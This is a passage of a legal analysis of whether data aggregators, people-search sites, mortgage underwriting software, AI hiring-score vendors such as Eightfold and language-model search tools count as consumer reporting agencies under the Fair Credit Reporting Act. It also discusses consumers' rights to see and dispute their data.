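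Most of the other conditions are easily met. Salary deposits and loan payments bear on credit capacity, and the lender pays the aggregator, which does this work regularly. The purpose is also clear in A's case, because A gave permission as part of a loan application. Thomson Reuters, by contrast, forbade such uses. Serving budgeting apps and payment services as well does not take the aggregator's loan business outside the Act, because an agency need only engage in the practice "in whole or in part." A's permission does not take it outside the Act either. A consumer's written instructions are one of the grounds on which an agency may release a report, but they have no bearing on whether the company is an agency.

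The remaining question is whether the aggregator assembles or evaluates information, or only carries it. The Act does not define "assembling" or "evaluating". FTC staff have read "assembling" as gathering, collecting or bringing together, and "evaluating" as appraising, assessing or making a judgment. In a 1998 letter, staff also wrote that an intermediary assembles or evaluates if it contributes to or determines the content it conveys. An intermediary that only delivers a sealed file would presumably do neither. Some courts require very little to meet this test. A federal court in Ohio held in 2002 that grouping arrest records from sheriffs' offices into a database was enough, even if the company did not change the records.

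How an aggregator handles the data therefore matters a good deal:

- An aggregator that relays one bank's records to the lender unchanged has the best argument for staying outside.
- One that fetches records from A's three banks and merges them into a single file has brought information together in the ordinary sense of the word "assemble".
- One that labels each transaction as salary, rent or loan payment has also made a judgment about it.

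The CFPB's 2024 proposal used labeling as its first example of assembling or evaluating. In the example, an aggregator collects bank data for a loan application and sorts withdrawals into types such as "rent" and "loan repayment" before sharing them with the lender. The agency never adopted that text, but there is still a good reason to read "evaluating" to include labeling. Accuracy is among the Act's stated purposes, and if the aggregator labels A's rent as transfers between friends, it gives the lender an error that was not in the bank's data.

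The proposal would also have treated an aggregator as a consumer reporting agency if it stored the data, checked a date of birth against another database, or changed two-digit years to four digits so that dates from different banks matched. These steps are harder to fit to the statute's definition, and almost any software that moves data performs one of them. Small businesses that the CFPB consulted warned that aggregators might stop transmitting data to avoid becoming agencies. Applicants with thin credit files could then lose their best evidence of creditworthiness.

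Aggregators can also argue that they keep no files on consumers and so don't resemble a credit bureau. The Act's definition of a reseller weakens that argument. A reseller is a consumer reporting agency that merges information from other agencies' databases and keeps no database of its own from which it produces new reports, so a company can be an agency without keeping such a database. Aggregators can argue, too, that they only supply a tool and the lender uses it to assemble the information. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument about Fannie Mae's software, and NCLC reports that companies selling criminal background checks and tenant screening now cite that decision. The decision applies poorly to an aggregator whose own models choose the labels.

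Under existing case law and staff guidance, an aggregator that labels transactions and sells them for underwriting is probably a consumer reporting agency, while one that only relays them may well not be. A consumer cannot tell which kind of aggregator is involved from the screen where they gave permission.

### Websites that publish records

Suppliers of web data can also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Background-check websites have argued that this protects them from FCRA claims because their data come from courts and other public bodies.

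*Henderson* concerned PublicData.com. According to the complaint, which the court had to accept as true at that stage, the site buys criminal, driving, voting and licensing records. It replaces the details of criminal charges with short summaries of its own, and sells 50 million searches and reports a year. It does not check for errors or respond to requests to correct them. A report on McBride implied that he had been convicted of every offense listed, although prosecutors had dropped several of the charges. He did not get the job he had applied for.

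The trial court dismissed all four FCRA claims under Section 230. The Fourth Circuit reversed in November 2022, for different reasons on different claims. It held that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it seeks to hold the company liable for giving third parties information with improper content. The claim that Public Data refused to give people their own files did not meet this test because it concerned a failure to send information to the person the information described. The claim that Public Data had not obtained the required certifications from employers, or given them a summary of consumers' rights, did not meet the test because it did not depend on improper content.

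Two other claims, about the accuracy of reports, came closer to publishing, but Section 230 protects a company only for content that others provided. Public Data had allegedly removed the outcomes of the charges and written misleading summaries, so the court reasoned that it had "materially contributed" to what made the reports unlawful.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Fourth Circuit Addresses Whether the CDA Bars Fair Credit Reporting Act Claims* describes the decision as the first by a federal appeals court on that question, and concludes that immunity under Section 230 of the CDA does not cover every such claim. Goldman (2022), in *Fourth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Zeran and Section 230*, argues that the court did extensive damage to Section 230 and seemed to rewrite core parts of its own leading precedent. The FTC, the CFPB and a large group of states had supported the plaintiffs.

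The decision did not settle whether Public Data is a consumer reporting agency, and the company could still contest that in the trial court. But the decision matters for input (e). If a people-search site sold A's lender an exact copy of a court record about another person, with that person's name and birth date, the site might still claim that Section 230 protects it from a suit over accuracy. If the site instead sold a summary that attributed the bankruptcy to A, the site would have created the error itself, and Section 230 would be much less likely to protect it.

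### The data-broker rule

The CFPB's proposal of December 2024 tried to move the trigger, the fact that brings a company under the Act, away from the supplier's intent. It would have written the two definitions into Regulation V, the agency's rules under the FCRA, for the first time. Besides its broad reading of "assembling or evaluating," it had three main triggers:

- Actual use: if anyone who received the information used it for an eligibility decision, the information was a consumer report, whatever the seller had known or intended.
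- Expected use: the test was what the seller expected or should have expected, and buyers further down the chain counted.
- Kind of data: a person's credit history, credit score, debt payments, and income or financial tier would generally count, whatever the purpose of the sale.

The CFPB illustrated actual use with a company that collects people's travel preferences and sells them for marketing. If a buyer used this data to decide whether to give someone credit, the company would be a consumer reporting agency, provided it met the other conditions. Kidd would have had a much stronger case under this rule.

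The four kinds of data form another closed list of inputs, based on what lenders already used. The list would include A's salary deposits and loan payments but not the device, the hour, the college or the web search. The CFPB noted that criminal records, eviction histories and alternative data could still be consumer reports based on their expected use. The list gave certainty about familiar data, and the other two triggers covered other data.

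The agency argued from the grammar of the Act that "used," "expected to be used" and "collected" must all describe the same thing. Companies collect information, not communications, so the question was how people use that kind of information, even if one particular sale had another purpose. The agency also argued that "used" must mean something different from "expected to be used," or Congress would not have written both. Finally, it argued that the narrower reading would create a loophole. The Act forbids consumer reporting agencies to sell consumer reports for most marketing. But if information sold for marketing is not a consumer report because the buyer will not use it for an eligibility decision, the ban would not apply to that sale unless the seller had collected the information for eligibility decisions.

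Consumer and privacy groups supported the rule mainly because of what brokers sell and to whom. EPIC (2025), a privacy organization, wrote that the rule would have made clear that many data brokers are consumer reporting agencies, with duties of privacy and accuracy. It listed scams, threats to national security and danger to survivors of domestic violence among the harms. The CFPB cited research in which buyers obtained the income, net worth and credit ratings of named service members with almost no vetting. It also cited marketing lists with titles such as "Rural and Barely Making It."

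These harms are serious, but few of them involve a refused loan or job, so critics could object that the proposal turned a law about eligibility decisions into a general privacy law. The Consumer Data Industry Association, the trade group for credit bureaus and background-check companies, said that the rule did not fit the plain words of the Act or the CFPB's power to make rules (CDIA, 2025). The obvious difficulty was the phrase "for the purpose of", which three appeals courts had already read to require intent. The CFPB would also have had to defend its reading without much deference from the courts, because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Loper Bright* in June 2024 that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means.

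The comment period closed in April 2025, and on 15 May the CFPB, under acting director Russell Vought, withdrew the proposed rule before any court had tested it. In its notice of the same title (2025), the agency explained that the proposal did not match its current interpretation of the Act, which it was revising, or its changed policy objectives. It added that commenters had raised doubts about the text and the agency's authority. It promised to issue a new proposal and take new comments if it decided that a rule was necessary. The withdrawal left the intent test in place in the Second, Seventh and Ninth Circuits, where a supplier's contracts, and its efforts to enforce them, can determine whether A has any rights over the supplier's data.

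## Deciding whether an AI scoring tool produces consumer reports

A scoring tool often runs inside a customer's own systems, so it can be unclear whether anyone is furnishing reports on consumers. To fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company must assemble or evaluate information on consumers in order to furnish consumer reports to third parties. A software company can argue that its customers do the assembling and that it sells them a program rather than reports. The main appeals court decision on this defense concerns mortgage software.

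### Fannie Mae's underwriting software

Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders, and its published Selling Guide sets out which loans it will buy. A lender can check a loan against the guide by hand or with Fannie Mae's program, Desktop Underwriter. To use the program, the lender enters details of the borrower and the property and imports the borrower's credit bureau reports. The program then produces findings on whether Fannie Mae would buy the loan, and nobody at Fannie Mae takes part in the individual check.

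The Ninth Circuit's *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019) arose from an error in those findings. In April 2008 Richard and Kristin Zabriskie sold their home in a short sale, in which the mortgage holder accepted less than they owed. Fannie Mae would not buy a new loan within two years of a short sale or within seven years of a foreclosure. After the Zabriskies had waited two years, three of the eight findings that lenders ran on them wrongly showed a foreclosure. The credit bureaus had no payment code for a short sale, and Fannie Mae had programmed its software to treat code 9 as a sign of foreclosure. Two lenders refused the Zabriskies, and they could not refinance between May 2012 and August 2013.

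The trial judge ruled that Fannie Mae was a consumer reporting agency. A jury awarded the Zabriskies $30,000, and the judge added about $721,000 in attorney's fees and costs. The Ninth Circuit reversed by two votes to one in January 2019, and in October it replaced its opinion with a narrower one.

In January, the Ninth Circuit gave two reasons why Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency. First, it found that Fannie Mae did not assemble or evaluate anything. Lenders entered the data, paid for the credit reports and decided when to run the program, so the program was their tool, and the court reasoned that a person who uses a tool is performing the act while "the tool's maker is not." The court cited 2011 FTC staff guidance, under which a company that sells software for processing credit reports is not an agency. Second, it found that Fannie Mae's purpose was to tell lenders which loans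 it would buy.

The October opinion kept only the reason about purpose. The court assumed, without deciding, that Fannie Mae assembled or evaluated information. It then read "purpose" as specific intent, as the Second Circuit had in *Kidd*, and found that Fannie Mae intended only to inform lenders about its own future purchases. It added that Congress designed Fannie Mae to deal with lenders, not borrowers, a role hard to reconcile with a consumer reporting agency's duty to explain files to consumers. A company that argues it merely sells a tool can still cite the FTC staff guidance, but it cannot cite *Zabriskie* as binding on that point.

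Judge Lasnik argued in dissent that the findings contradicted the majority's account of their purpose. They were five or six pages long and covered the borrower's credit history, income and risk factors. One of the three possible recommendations was "Approve/Ineligible", meaning the risk was acceptable but Fannie Mae would not buy the loan. A company that only wanted to announce its purchases would not need that category. The majority replied that the program added no new information about the borrower, because the foreclosure message merely reflected a bureau's code. But none of the bureau reports mentioned a foreclosure. Lasnik has the stronger argument here, since the lenders learned something from Fannie Mae that was not in the reports.

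Lasnik also answered the tool argument, although the majority no longer relied on it. Lenders could reach the program only through Fannie Mae's website or connected loan systems, and it ran on Fannie Mae's network. The contract called Fannie Mae the lender's agent for obtaining credit data. Only Fannie Mae could correct how the program read code 9, and it changed the software in 2013. Lasnik compared the arrangement to a company that owns a laser measurer, takes the measurements itself and sells the readings with a recommendation. The staff letter behind the FTC guidance, by contrast, had assumed that the software seller kept no connection to the information.

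A different Ninth Circuit panel had already let the same theory against Fannie Mae survive a motion to dismiss in *McCalmont v. FNMA*, an unpublished 2017 decision. Judge Bea dissented, reasoning that the findings described whether the loan was eligible for purchase and communicated nothing about the borrowers. The worker advocacy group NELP supported a rehearing of *Zabriskie* and called the January reasoning "most worrisome". The full court declined to rehear the case, but the amended opinion left that reasoning out.

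### The suit against Eightfold

Eightfold AI sells hiring software to more than 100 companies, including Microsoft and PayPal. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), two job applicants allege that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports. They filed the class action in a California state court on 20 January 2026. Eightfold moved it to the federal court for the Northern District of California (No. 3:26-cv-1768), according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

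Erin Kistler, who has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied for several jobs at PayPal in December 2025 through web addresses that contained "eightfold.ai". Sruti Bhaumik applied for a program manager job in responsible AI at Microsoft in July 2025 and received an automated rejection two days later. Neither got an interview for any job she sought through Eightfold. Their suit alleges that they never saw what Eightfold told employers about them. It does not allege discrimination, although one of their lawyers, Jenny Yang, used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

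Eightfold's Match Score runs from 0 to 5 in steps of half a point. According to the complaint, which draws on the company's own engineering posts, Eightfold's system produces it as follows:

1. A language model compares the applicant's experience with the job description. It can recognize that a data scientist at an insurer and a machine learning engineer at a payments company may do similar work.
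2. The system calculates features such as the overlap in skills, the fit of seniority, the likelihood that the person would join such a company, and the resemblance to strong employees in the same job.
3. Another model combines the features into a prediction of success. It learned to do so from tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes.

Recruiters then see the applicants in ranked order. The plaintiffs quote Eightfold's marketing, which advertises profiles of more than a billion people. They allege that the company also collects social media profiles, location data and device activity, and infers applicants' attitudes and intelligence. According to Akin Gump, they also allege that the system labels applicants, for example as a "team player" or an "introvert", before any human reads the application. These labels clearly bear on "personal characteristics",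 one of the Act's seven traits.

The federal claims rest on rules specific to hiring. An employer must tell an applicant in a separate document that it will obtain a consumer report, and get written permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, it must provide a copy. An agency may sell a report for hiring only after the employer certifies that it follows these rules. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold never obtained these certifications.

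The plaintiffs also sue under California's unfair competition law and the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act of 1975, which imposes similar duties for reports on character, reputation and way of life. Someone who sues alone under the 1975 act can recover their actual damages or $10,000, whichever is greater, but the $10,000 minimum does not apply in class actions such as *Kistler*.

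### The CFPB's circular on worker scores

The plaintiffs base part of their argument on the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-06* (24 October 2024), which says employers may not use background dossiers, algorithmic scores and similar third-party reports on workers without following the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Orrick's *CFPB provides guidance on employer responsibilities and surveillance under the FCRA* (2024) lists what the agency meant these reports to cover, including public records, employment history, collective bargaining activity, and assessments of a worker's performance or level of risk.

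The circular's reasoning about software depended on where the developer gets its data. As the *Kistler* complaint quotes it, a company could "assemble" or "evaluate" information if it collects consumer data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers, or if it generates scores with data from anywhere other than the employer receiving them, such as its other customers or public sources. On this view, a program that ranks a warehouse's workers solely from the warehouse's own records would probably count as mere software. The CFPB noted in the Federal Register version that even conventional algorithms may rely on outside data, for instance to compare a worker's output with an industry standard.

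The CFPB rescinded the circular in May 2025, less than seven months after issuing it. Built In, a technology careers site, mentions the rescission in its account of the Eightfold suit. The CFPB still has its 2024 announcement online, marked as archived and possibly outdated. The circular was guidance, so rescinding it did not change the statute. A judge can still find the circular's reasoning persuasive, but has less reason to give weight to a reading that the agency has abandoned.

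The rescission may matter more for damages. Under the federal act, a person can recover between $100 and $1,000 without proving a loss only if the violation was willful. Proving a loss is hard for people who cannot show they would have been hired. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court found no willful violation where a company had followed a plausible reading of an unclear text and neither an appeals court nor the FTC had warned against that reading. The *Kistler* plaintiffs cite the circular as evidence that Eightfold knew the law, but every application that the complaint dates precisely came after the rescission. An individual suit for the $10,000 under California law would not require proof of willfulness.

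### What each side argues

Eightfold moved to dismiss in April 2026, arguing that the Act has nothing to do with software that employers build into their own HR systems to analyze information consumers provide (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In its July reply, Eightfold added that it compiles no dossiers from third parties and sells no reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). No ruling on the motion had appeared by early December 2026.

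The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold gathers information on applicants from several places and judges it with its own models, which matches the ordinary meaning of "assembling" and "evaluating." Eightfold answers that the employer does this, using Eightfold's program. TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* supports the company, comparing it to a firm that sells database software, which does not become a reporting agency when customers store personal data in it. The article suggests that courts ask who gathered and analyzed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled the system.

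The alleged facts do not clearly favor Eightfold on these questions. Unlike database software, Eightfold's tool scores the people whose data it processes. The plaintiffs also allege that Eightfold trains the scoring model, receives applications through its own web addresses and keeps applicants' data for later use with other applicants and other jobs. If that is right, Eightfold has the continuing connection to the data that the FTC's software seller lacked. Eightfold would have a stronger case if each employer ran a separate copy of the program and Eightfold never saw the applicants' data.

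*Zabriskie* binds the federal court in California, but what remains of it does not help Eightfold much. Fannie Mae won because it used its scores to tell lenders what it would do itself. Eightfold does not hire the applicants it scores, and employers buy the scores to choose among applicants. The intent test protected Thomson Reuters because the company forbade the use of its data for hiring. The plaintiffs can easily meet that test against Eightfold if the scores are reports at all.

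Eightfold could try a version of Judge Bea's argument. Its documentation describes the Match Score as "not a stand-alone score for a candidate", because it measures the fit between a person and a particular job. But a lender's credit score also predicts how a person will perform in one kind of relationship, and an employer that sees 1.5 beside Kistler's name learns what the software predicts about Kistler. Even if the number is useless for any other job, the Act does not require a report to be useful for more than one job.

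The parties disagree about whether Eightfold scores applicants using data from outside sources. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* reports that Eightfold told the press it does not "scrape social media and the like," and an account in the National Law Review quotes the company as relying on data that candidates share or customers provide. The plaintiffs point to Eightfold's privacy policy, which names LinkedIn, GitHub and the programming forum Stack Overflow as sources for candidate profiles. Both accounts could be partly true. The company might use its billion profiles to train models and find potential recruits while scoring each applicant mainly from a résumé. Kistler and Bhaumik have not seen their own scores, so they allege what went into them only "upon information and belief". A court considering a motion to dismiss accepts plausible factual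 allegations, so Eightfold's denial cannot settle the dispute yet.

Even if Eightfold used only résumés, it might still be covered by the Act. The definition of an agency refers to "information on consumers" and does not require that the information come from anyone other than the consumer. The law firm ZwillGen suggests that if the inputs come largely from applicants, a court could regard the applicants as controlling what the algorithm screens. That is a sensible reason to worry less about the inputs, but the software can still misread them. If it reads 9 years of experience in a résumé that correctly says 19, the employer receives a wrong report even though the applicant made no mistake.

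The law firm Epstein Becker Green writes in the National Law Review that Eightfold might rely on the exclusion for a company's own transactions and experiences with a consumer. *Sweet v. LinkedIn* would support that argument, because the court treated job histories that users had typed in as first-party data. But a prediction of whom a person will work for next is hard to describe as solely Eightfold's experience with that person.

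A vendor's training data might also make it a consumer reporting agency. Suppose a vendor learns from a million old applications and then scores A from A's résumé alone. The vendor has assembled information on a million consumers in order to produce reports, which may be all that the Act's text requires, and the CFPB took roughly this view in 2024. But this reading could also cover a firm that derived a simple scorecard from old loan files and sold the formula to lenders, even though the firm never learned an applicant's name and had no file to show anybody. A court that wants the Act to cover Eightfold could more cautiously rely on what the company does with each applicant's data.

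Eightfold stresses that employers use its software internally and decide whom to hire. The plaintiffs reply that employers typically look only at highly ranked candidates, so the software often discards people before a human sees them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law*, an article that takes the plaintiffs' side, argues that the Act's duties can apply whether a recruiter, a set of rules or a machine learning model decides. That is true once the data count as a consumer report, but the dispute is over whether they do.

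Whether Eightfold or the employer makes the hiring decision probably matters less than either side suggests. A consumer report only has to serve as "a factor" in a decision, and credit bureaus have never decided who gets a loan. So when Eightfold says that employers decide, it is describing the normal relationship between a consumer reporting agency and its customer.

A vendor might do better by claiming a larger part in the decision. FTC staff have said that companies jointly involved in a decision can share consumer reports without becoming agencies. In 2004, a federal court in Pennsylvania applied this "joint user" idea to Freddie Mac, another buyer of mortgages, but a court in Connecticut rejected it in 2009 as contrary to the Act's purpose. Lasnik thought it failed for Fannie Mae, whose involvement ended when it delivered its findings. The argument is also risky for hiring vendors. In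 *Mobley v. Workday*, summarized in Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), a vendor's alleged role in rejecting candidates exposed it to discrimination claims as the employers' agent.

If the plaintiffs win, vendors like Eightfold would need procedures for accuracy and disputes, and their customers would have to treat a score like a background check. An employer that wanted to pass over everybody who scored below 3 would first have to send those applicants their reports.

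### A language model that searches the web

Input (e) in A's case is a language model's summary of a web search. No court has decided whether the developer of a general-purpose language model can be a consumer reporting agency, and the *Kistler* suit concerns a product made for hiring. For A's lender, the answer depends on who set up the search and who ran it.

| Arrangement | Who assembles or evaluates | Likely position under the Act |
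|---|---|---|
| The lender writes its own instructions for a general-purpose model | The lender, for itself | No agency |
| A screening firm runs searches on a general-purpose model and sells the summaries to lenders | The screening firm | The screening firm is an agency |
| A screening firm licenses a program that the lender installs and controls | Disputed | Unsettled |
| The model's developer markets a service for vetting borrowers | The developer | The developer is an agency |

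The closest judicial comments on whether a model's developer is a consumer reporting agency concern search engines. At the first *Zabriskie* argument, the couple's lawyer conceded that Google or Microsoft would not have been an agency if it had written Desktop Underwriter. Judge Lasnik was less sure. He accepted that Google does not act as its users' agent when they run a search and has no stake in the results. But if Google had built the underwriting program, he wrote, a court would have to ask whether Google was assembling data at a customer's request and whether the output mattered to Google.

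A language model does more than an ordinary search engine because it chooses among the pages, merges their contents and writes a conclusion. If the summary attributes a stranger's bankruptcy to A, the mistake appears on none of the pages, just as the Zabriskies' foreclosure appeared in none of the bureau reports. When the developer runs the search and writes the summary on its own servers for a fee, it is hard to deny that someone other than the lender has evaluated information on A. The argument that the developer merely provides a tool is weaker here than it was for Fannie Mae, because the lenders using Fannie Mae's software supplied the data.

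The developer's better defense is that it does not intend its answers to serve as consumer reports. It sells the same service to people who want recipes and people who want help with code. Even before its rescission, the CFPB's circular covered training data that a company collected to score workers. A developer that trained on a large part of the web may well have collected pages about A, but not to assess A. Under the intent test, such a developer is very likely outside the Act. If it advertised the model to lenders for checking applicants' reputations, it would lose this defense and be in much the same position as Spokeo, the people-search company that marketed its profiles to recruiters.

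A screening firm that wraps a general-purpose model in a product for lenders decides what to search for and which sites to trust, and it writes the instructions for turning the results into a judgment on the applicant. It charges for that judgment, which lenders want for credit decisions. If the firm runs the system itself, it meets every element of the definition, even though another company's model wrote the sentences. The definition depends on who assembles or evaluates information and for what purpose, and a firm can assemble and evaluate information with rented software. The January reasoning in *Zabriskie* works against the screening firm, because if the user of a tool is the one who acts, the firm is the one acting when it uses the model.

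It is harder to decide whether the tool produces consumer reports if the firm only licenses a program that the lender installs, configures and runs with its own account at the model's developer. The FTC's software seller example would fit that arrangement reasonably well. It would fit less well if the firm kept updating a central list of sources or stored summaries to reuse for other lenders.

In A's case, the lender's own staff set up the search, so there is probably no consumer reporting agency. The lender assembled and evaluated the information but gave no report to a third party. A would have at most the weaker right to ask for the nature of information that came from outside sources. If a screening firm had sold the lender the same paragraph, A could have demanded to see it and disputed the bankruptcy.

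The Act assumes that compiling a dossier takes a specialized organization, as it did in 1970, when investigators had to interview neighbors. A lender can now compile a rough one by giving an AI model a paragraph of instructions. Some lenders and employers may do this work in-house for ordinary reasons such as cost, and others may do it to avoid the Act, but applicants lose the same rights in both cases.

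### What a ban in the terms of use changes

Under *Kidd*, a developer's ban on using its model for credit or hiring decisions helps to show that the developer does not intend to furnish consumer reports, but how much it helps depends on enforcement. A developer that puts one sentence in its terms and never looks at how customers use the model has much weaker evidence than Thomson Reuters had. If a single account sends thousands of requests a day, each with a name, an address and a question about repaying debts, a developer that reviews its traffic for abuse would have difficulty claiming that it did not know about this use. A jury could treat its inaction as a sign of intent.

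Terms that permit hiring or lending decisions as long as a human reviews the output could leave the developer worse off than a ban on those uses, because they show that the developer expects the output to be a factor in those decisions. Human review is a sensible safeguard against error, but the Act contains no exception for it.

A ban in the developer's terms does not change the screening firm's status. A firm that breaks those terms to build its product still assembles reports for lenders and intends to sell them. The ban also gives A nothing directly, because the contract is between the developer and its customer. The developer could close the lender's account, but only if it found out about the misuse, and A, who has the most reason to report it, may not know which model the lender used.

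## Letting people see and correct the data about them

If a supplier of data on A is a consumer reporting agency, A has rights against it, and its customers have duties too. Most of these rules work best for separate, dated entries that somebody can check against another record, such as a late payment, and less well for a prediction about A.

### The duties in order

An agency may release a report only for a purpose the Act permits, such as a loan application. The U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures* require customers to identify themselves, certify why they want the report and promise not to use it for anything else. These requirements suit a lender that orders one report for one application, but they are harder to apply to a vendor that keeps résumés and reuses them to train a model, because nobody orders a report when the training happens.

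A can then ask the agency for everything in the file and, in most cases, the sources of that information. The Act defines a file as information that the agency has "recorded and retained" (U.S. Code, 2022). If an agency has a language model write a summary, then sells the summary and deletes it, the agency may have nothing left to show A.

The U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers* also lets a consumer reporting agency leave some inferences out of the file it shows someone, namely "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors". A separate provision lets people request a credit score and up to four main factors that lowered it, but it covers only scores that predict credit behavior, such as default. If a court found that the hiring vendor Eightfold was a consumer reporting agency, Eightfold could still argue that its Match Score is a predictor it need not disclose. Applicants could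 reply that the exception covers only predictors of risk.

In January 2024, the CFPB said in an advisory opinion that when a company gives its customers only a summary, such as a tenant screening score, it must show the consumer the information behind it (Smith and Bartholomew 2025, *Fair Credit Reporting Act Update*). The CFPB withdrew the opinion in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

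Agencies must also follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" of the information about a person. When an error gets through anyway, the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* sets out the steps:

1. A tells the agency that an "item of information" in the file is wrong or incomplete.
2. Within five business days, the agency passes the dispute and A's evidence to the furnisher, the company that supplied the item.
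3. The agency investigates free of charge within 30 days, or up to 45 if A sends more relevant information during that time.
4. If the item is wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify, the agency corrects or deletes it. It can restore a deleted item only if the furnisher certifies that the item is right.
5. Within five business days of finishing, the agency sends A the result and a revised report. If A asks, it also notifies those who received the deleted item in the past six months, or two years for employers.

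The agency can drop a dispute that it reasonably judges frivolous, for instance because A gave too little information to investigate. The Third Circuit held in 2023 that a furnisher cannot dismiss as frivolous a dispute it receives from the agency. If the investigation does not resolve the dispute, A can add a statement to the file. The agency may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps A write it. Later reports must include the statement or a summary of it. A loan officer might read the statement, but a model whose inputs are payment codes and balances probably will not use it.

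The Act requires an employer to send an applicant the report and a description of their rights before rejecting them. It sets no waiting period, so the applicant may have little time to correct an error. Still, an applicant who reads a false theft conviction, like the one in Lindsey Kidd's report, knows at once that it is wrong and where to find proof, whereas a "match score 2 of 5" is hard to check because the applicant has nothing to compare it with.

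### Time limits that need a date

The Act also makes agencies leave old information out of their reports. The U.S. Code lists what they must omit, and almost every time limit runs from a dated event:

| Item | Limit | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 10 years | The court's order |
| Lawsuit, civil judgment or arrest | 7 years, or until the statute of limitations expires if that is later | Date of entry |
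| Paid tax lien | 7 years | Payment |
| Debt sent to collections or written off | 7 years | 180 days after the missed payments began |
| Any other adverse item, except a criminal conviction | 7 years | The item's own date |

If A stopped paying a credit card on 1 March 2019 and the bank later wrote off the debt, the seven years began in late August 2019 and ended in late August 2026. Anyone with the payment record can calculate these dates.

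A behavioral score has no such date. The vendor calculates it when a customer asks, so it is always new, even if the model used a debt from nine years ago. The Act forbids a report "containing" the old debt, and a single number does not obviously contain it. A court might see this as evasion, but little in the Act's text supports that view.

The last row names no type of data, but it covers only adverse items that have an age. "Introvert" may count against an applicant for a sales job and in favor of one for night security work, and nobody becomes an introvert on a particular day. If the seven years ran from the day the software produced the label, the vendor could restart them by running the software again.

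The Act has better safeguards for opinions about character when they come from people. An agency that interviews A's neighbors for an investigative report must try to confirm anything adverse with a second source who has direct knowledge, unless the first source is the best available. After three months, it can't reuse adverse information from the report without verifying it again, unless the information is a public record. These rules would work well for a label like "introvert", but they only cover reports based on personal interviews, not software that infers the label from a résumé.

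The time limits also do not apply to reports for loans of $150,000 or more, or for jobs paying $75,000 or more. Congress last raised those amounts in 1996. Many of the professional jobs that employers fill with scoring software now pay more than $75,000.

### How often the records are wrong

The best-known study of errors in credit files is one the FTC sent to Congress in December 2012. Researchers helped 1,001 people review nearly 3,000 of their reports from the three national bureaus and dispute what looked wrong. About 26% found at least one error that might matter to a lender. After the disputes, 21% had a bureau change at least one report, 13% saw a credit score change, and about 5% moved into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper car loan. The 21% may somewhat overstate how many people had errors, because bureaus must also delete items they cannot verify.

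Criminal background checks may be worse. Lageson and Stewart (2024), in *The Problem with Criminal Records*, compared official state records for 101 people in New Jersey with two commercial checks, one from a company regulated by federal law and one from a company that is not. The regulated check listed at least one false entry for 60% of the participants, and the unregulated check did so for 50%. Each check omitted at least one true entry for around nine in ten participants. The sample is too small for a national estimate, but the regulated check was no better than the unregulated one.

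Enforcement cases show how errors arise, though they don't give error rates. Smith and Bartholomew describe a complaint from October 2023 in which the FTC and the CFPB alleged that TransUnion's tenant screening subsidiary listed one eviction case several times, reported outdated outcomes and included sealed records. In September 2024, the CFPB alleged that TD Bank had reported on hundreds of thousands of deposit accounts that it suspected or knew to be fraudulent. The bank identified many of them in January 2022 but did not fully fix the problem until August 2023.

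Both studies depend on comparing the report with either the person's own knowledge or an official record. Researchers could similarly count the résumés that a scoring tool misread, but to count wrong match scores they would first have to decide what the right ones were.

### Sessa and the verifiability test

A person who sues over an inaccurate report has to show that it was inaccurate, but the Act does not define inaccuracy. The leading case is the Second Circuit's *Sessa v. Trans Union, LLC* (2023). Gia Sessa leased a Subaru with an option to buy it at the end for $19,444.07. A credit union reported that price to Trans Union as a final payment she owed, and Trans Union listed it as a debt. The trial judge ruled for Trans Union because the mistake concerned the meaning of a contract. The judge also said that an agency is liable only if its report does not match what the furnisher sent.

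The appeals court rejected that rule, which would have limited claims to copying errors. It held that an error of law or fact can support a claim if the information is "objectively and readily verifiable". Anybody who read Sessa's lease could see that it contained an option and no debt. The court still sent the case back for a decision on whether Trans Union had followed reasonable procedures, because an agency that did so is not liable for an error.

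The test came from the Second Circuit's *Mader v. Experian* (2023), decided six months earlier. Michael Mader's bankruptcy order released him from "all dischargeable debts" without saying whether that included his private student loan. The answer depended on an unsettled point of bankruptcy law and on how the lender had funded the loan. The court held that Experian did not have to work that out. The court relied on a 1971 dictionary that defined accuracy as freedom from error, or as conformity to truth or to a standard or model. That definition supports the word "objectively" in the test better than the word "readily", because a false statement can be hard to check.

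### Where other courts stand

Most appeals courts that have recently considered the question agree with the Second Circuit. The Eleventh Circuit adopted the Second Circuit's test in 2024, in a case about timeshare debts. The Fourth Circuit followed in March 2025 in *Roberts v. Carter-Young*, where a tenant disputed a landlord's bill for damage, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fourth Circuit Issues Ruling on Furnishers Duty to Investigate Legal Disputes* (2025). The Fifth and Tenth Circuits have also adopted it. The Ninth Circuit asks whether information is patently incorrect or materially misleading.

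The Seventh Circuit still distinguishes legal disputes from factual ones. On 30 July 2026 it ruled against a woman whose credit report showed a mortgage balance of $145,952 after she had given up the house and completed bankruptcy. Orrick's *Seventh Circuit affirms dismissal of FCRA claim over reported mortgage debt* (2026) notes that her discharge order did not mention the mortgage, and that the court limited its decision to those facts.

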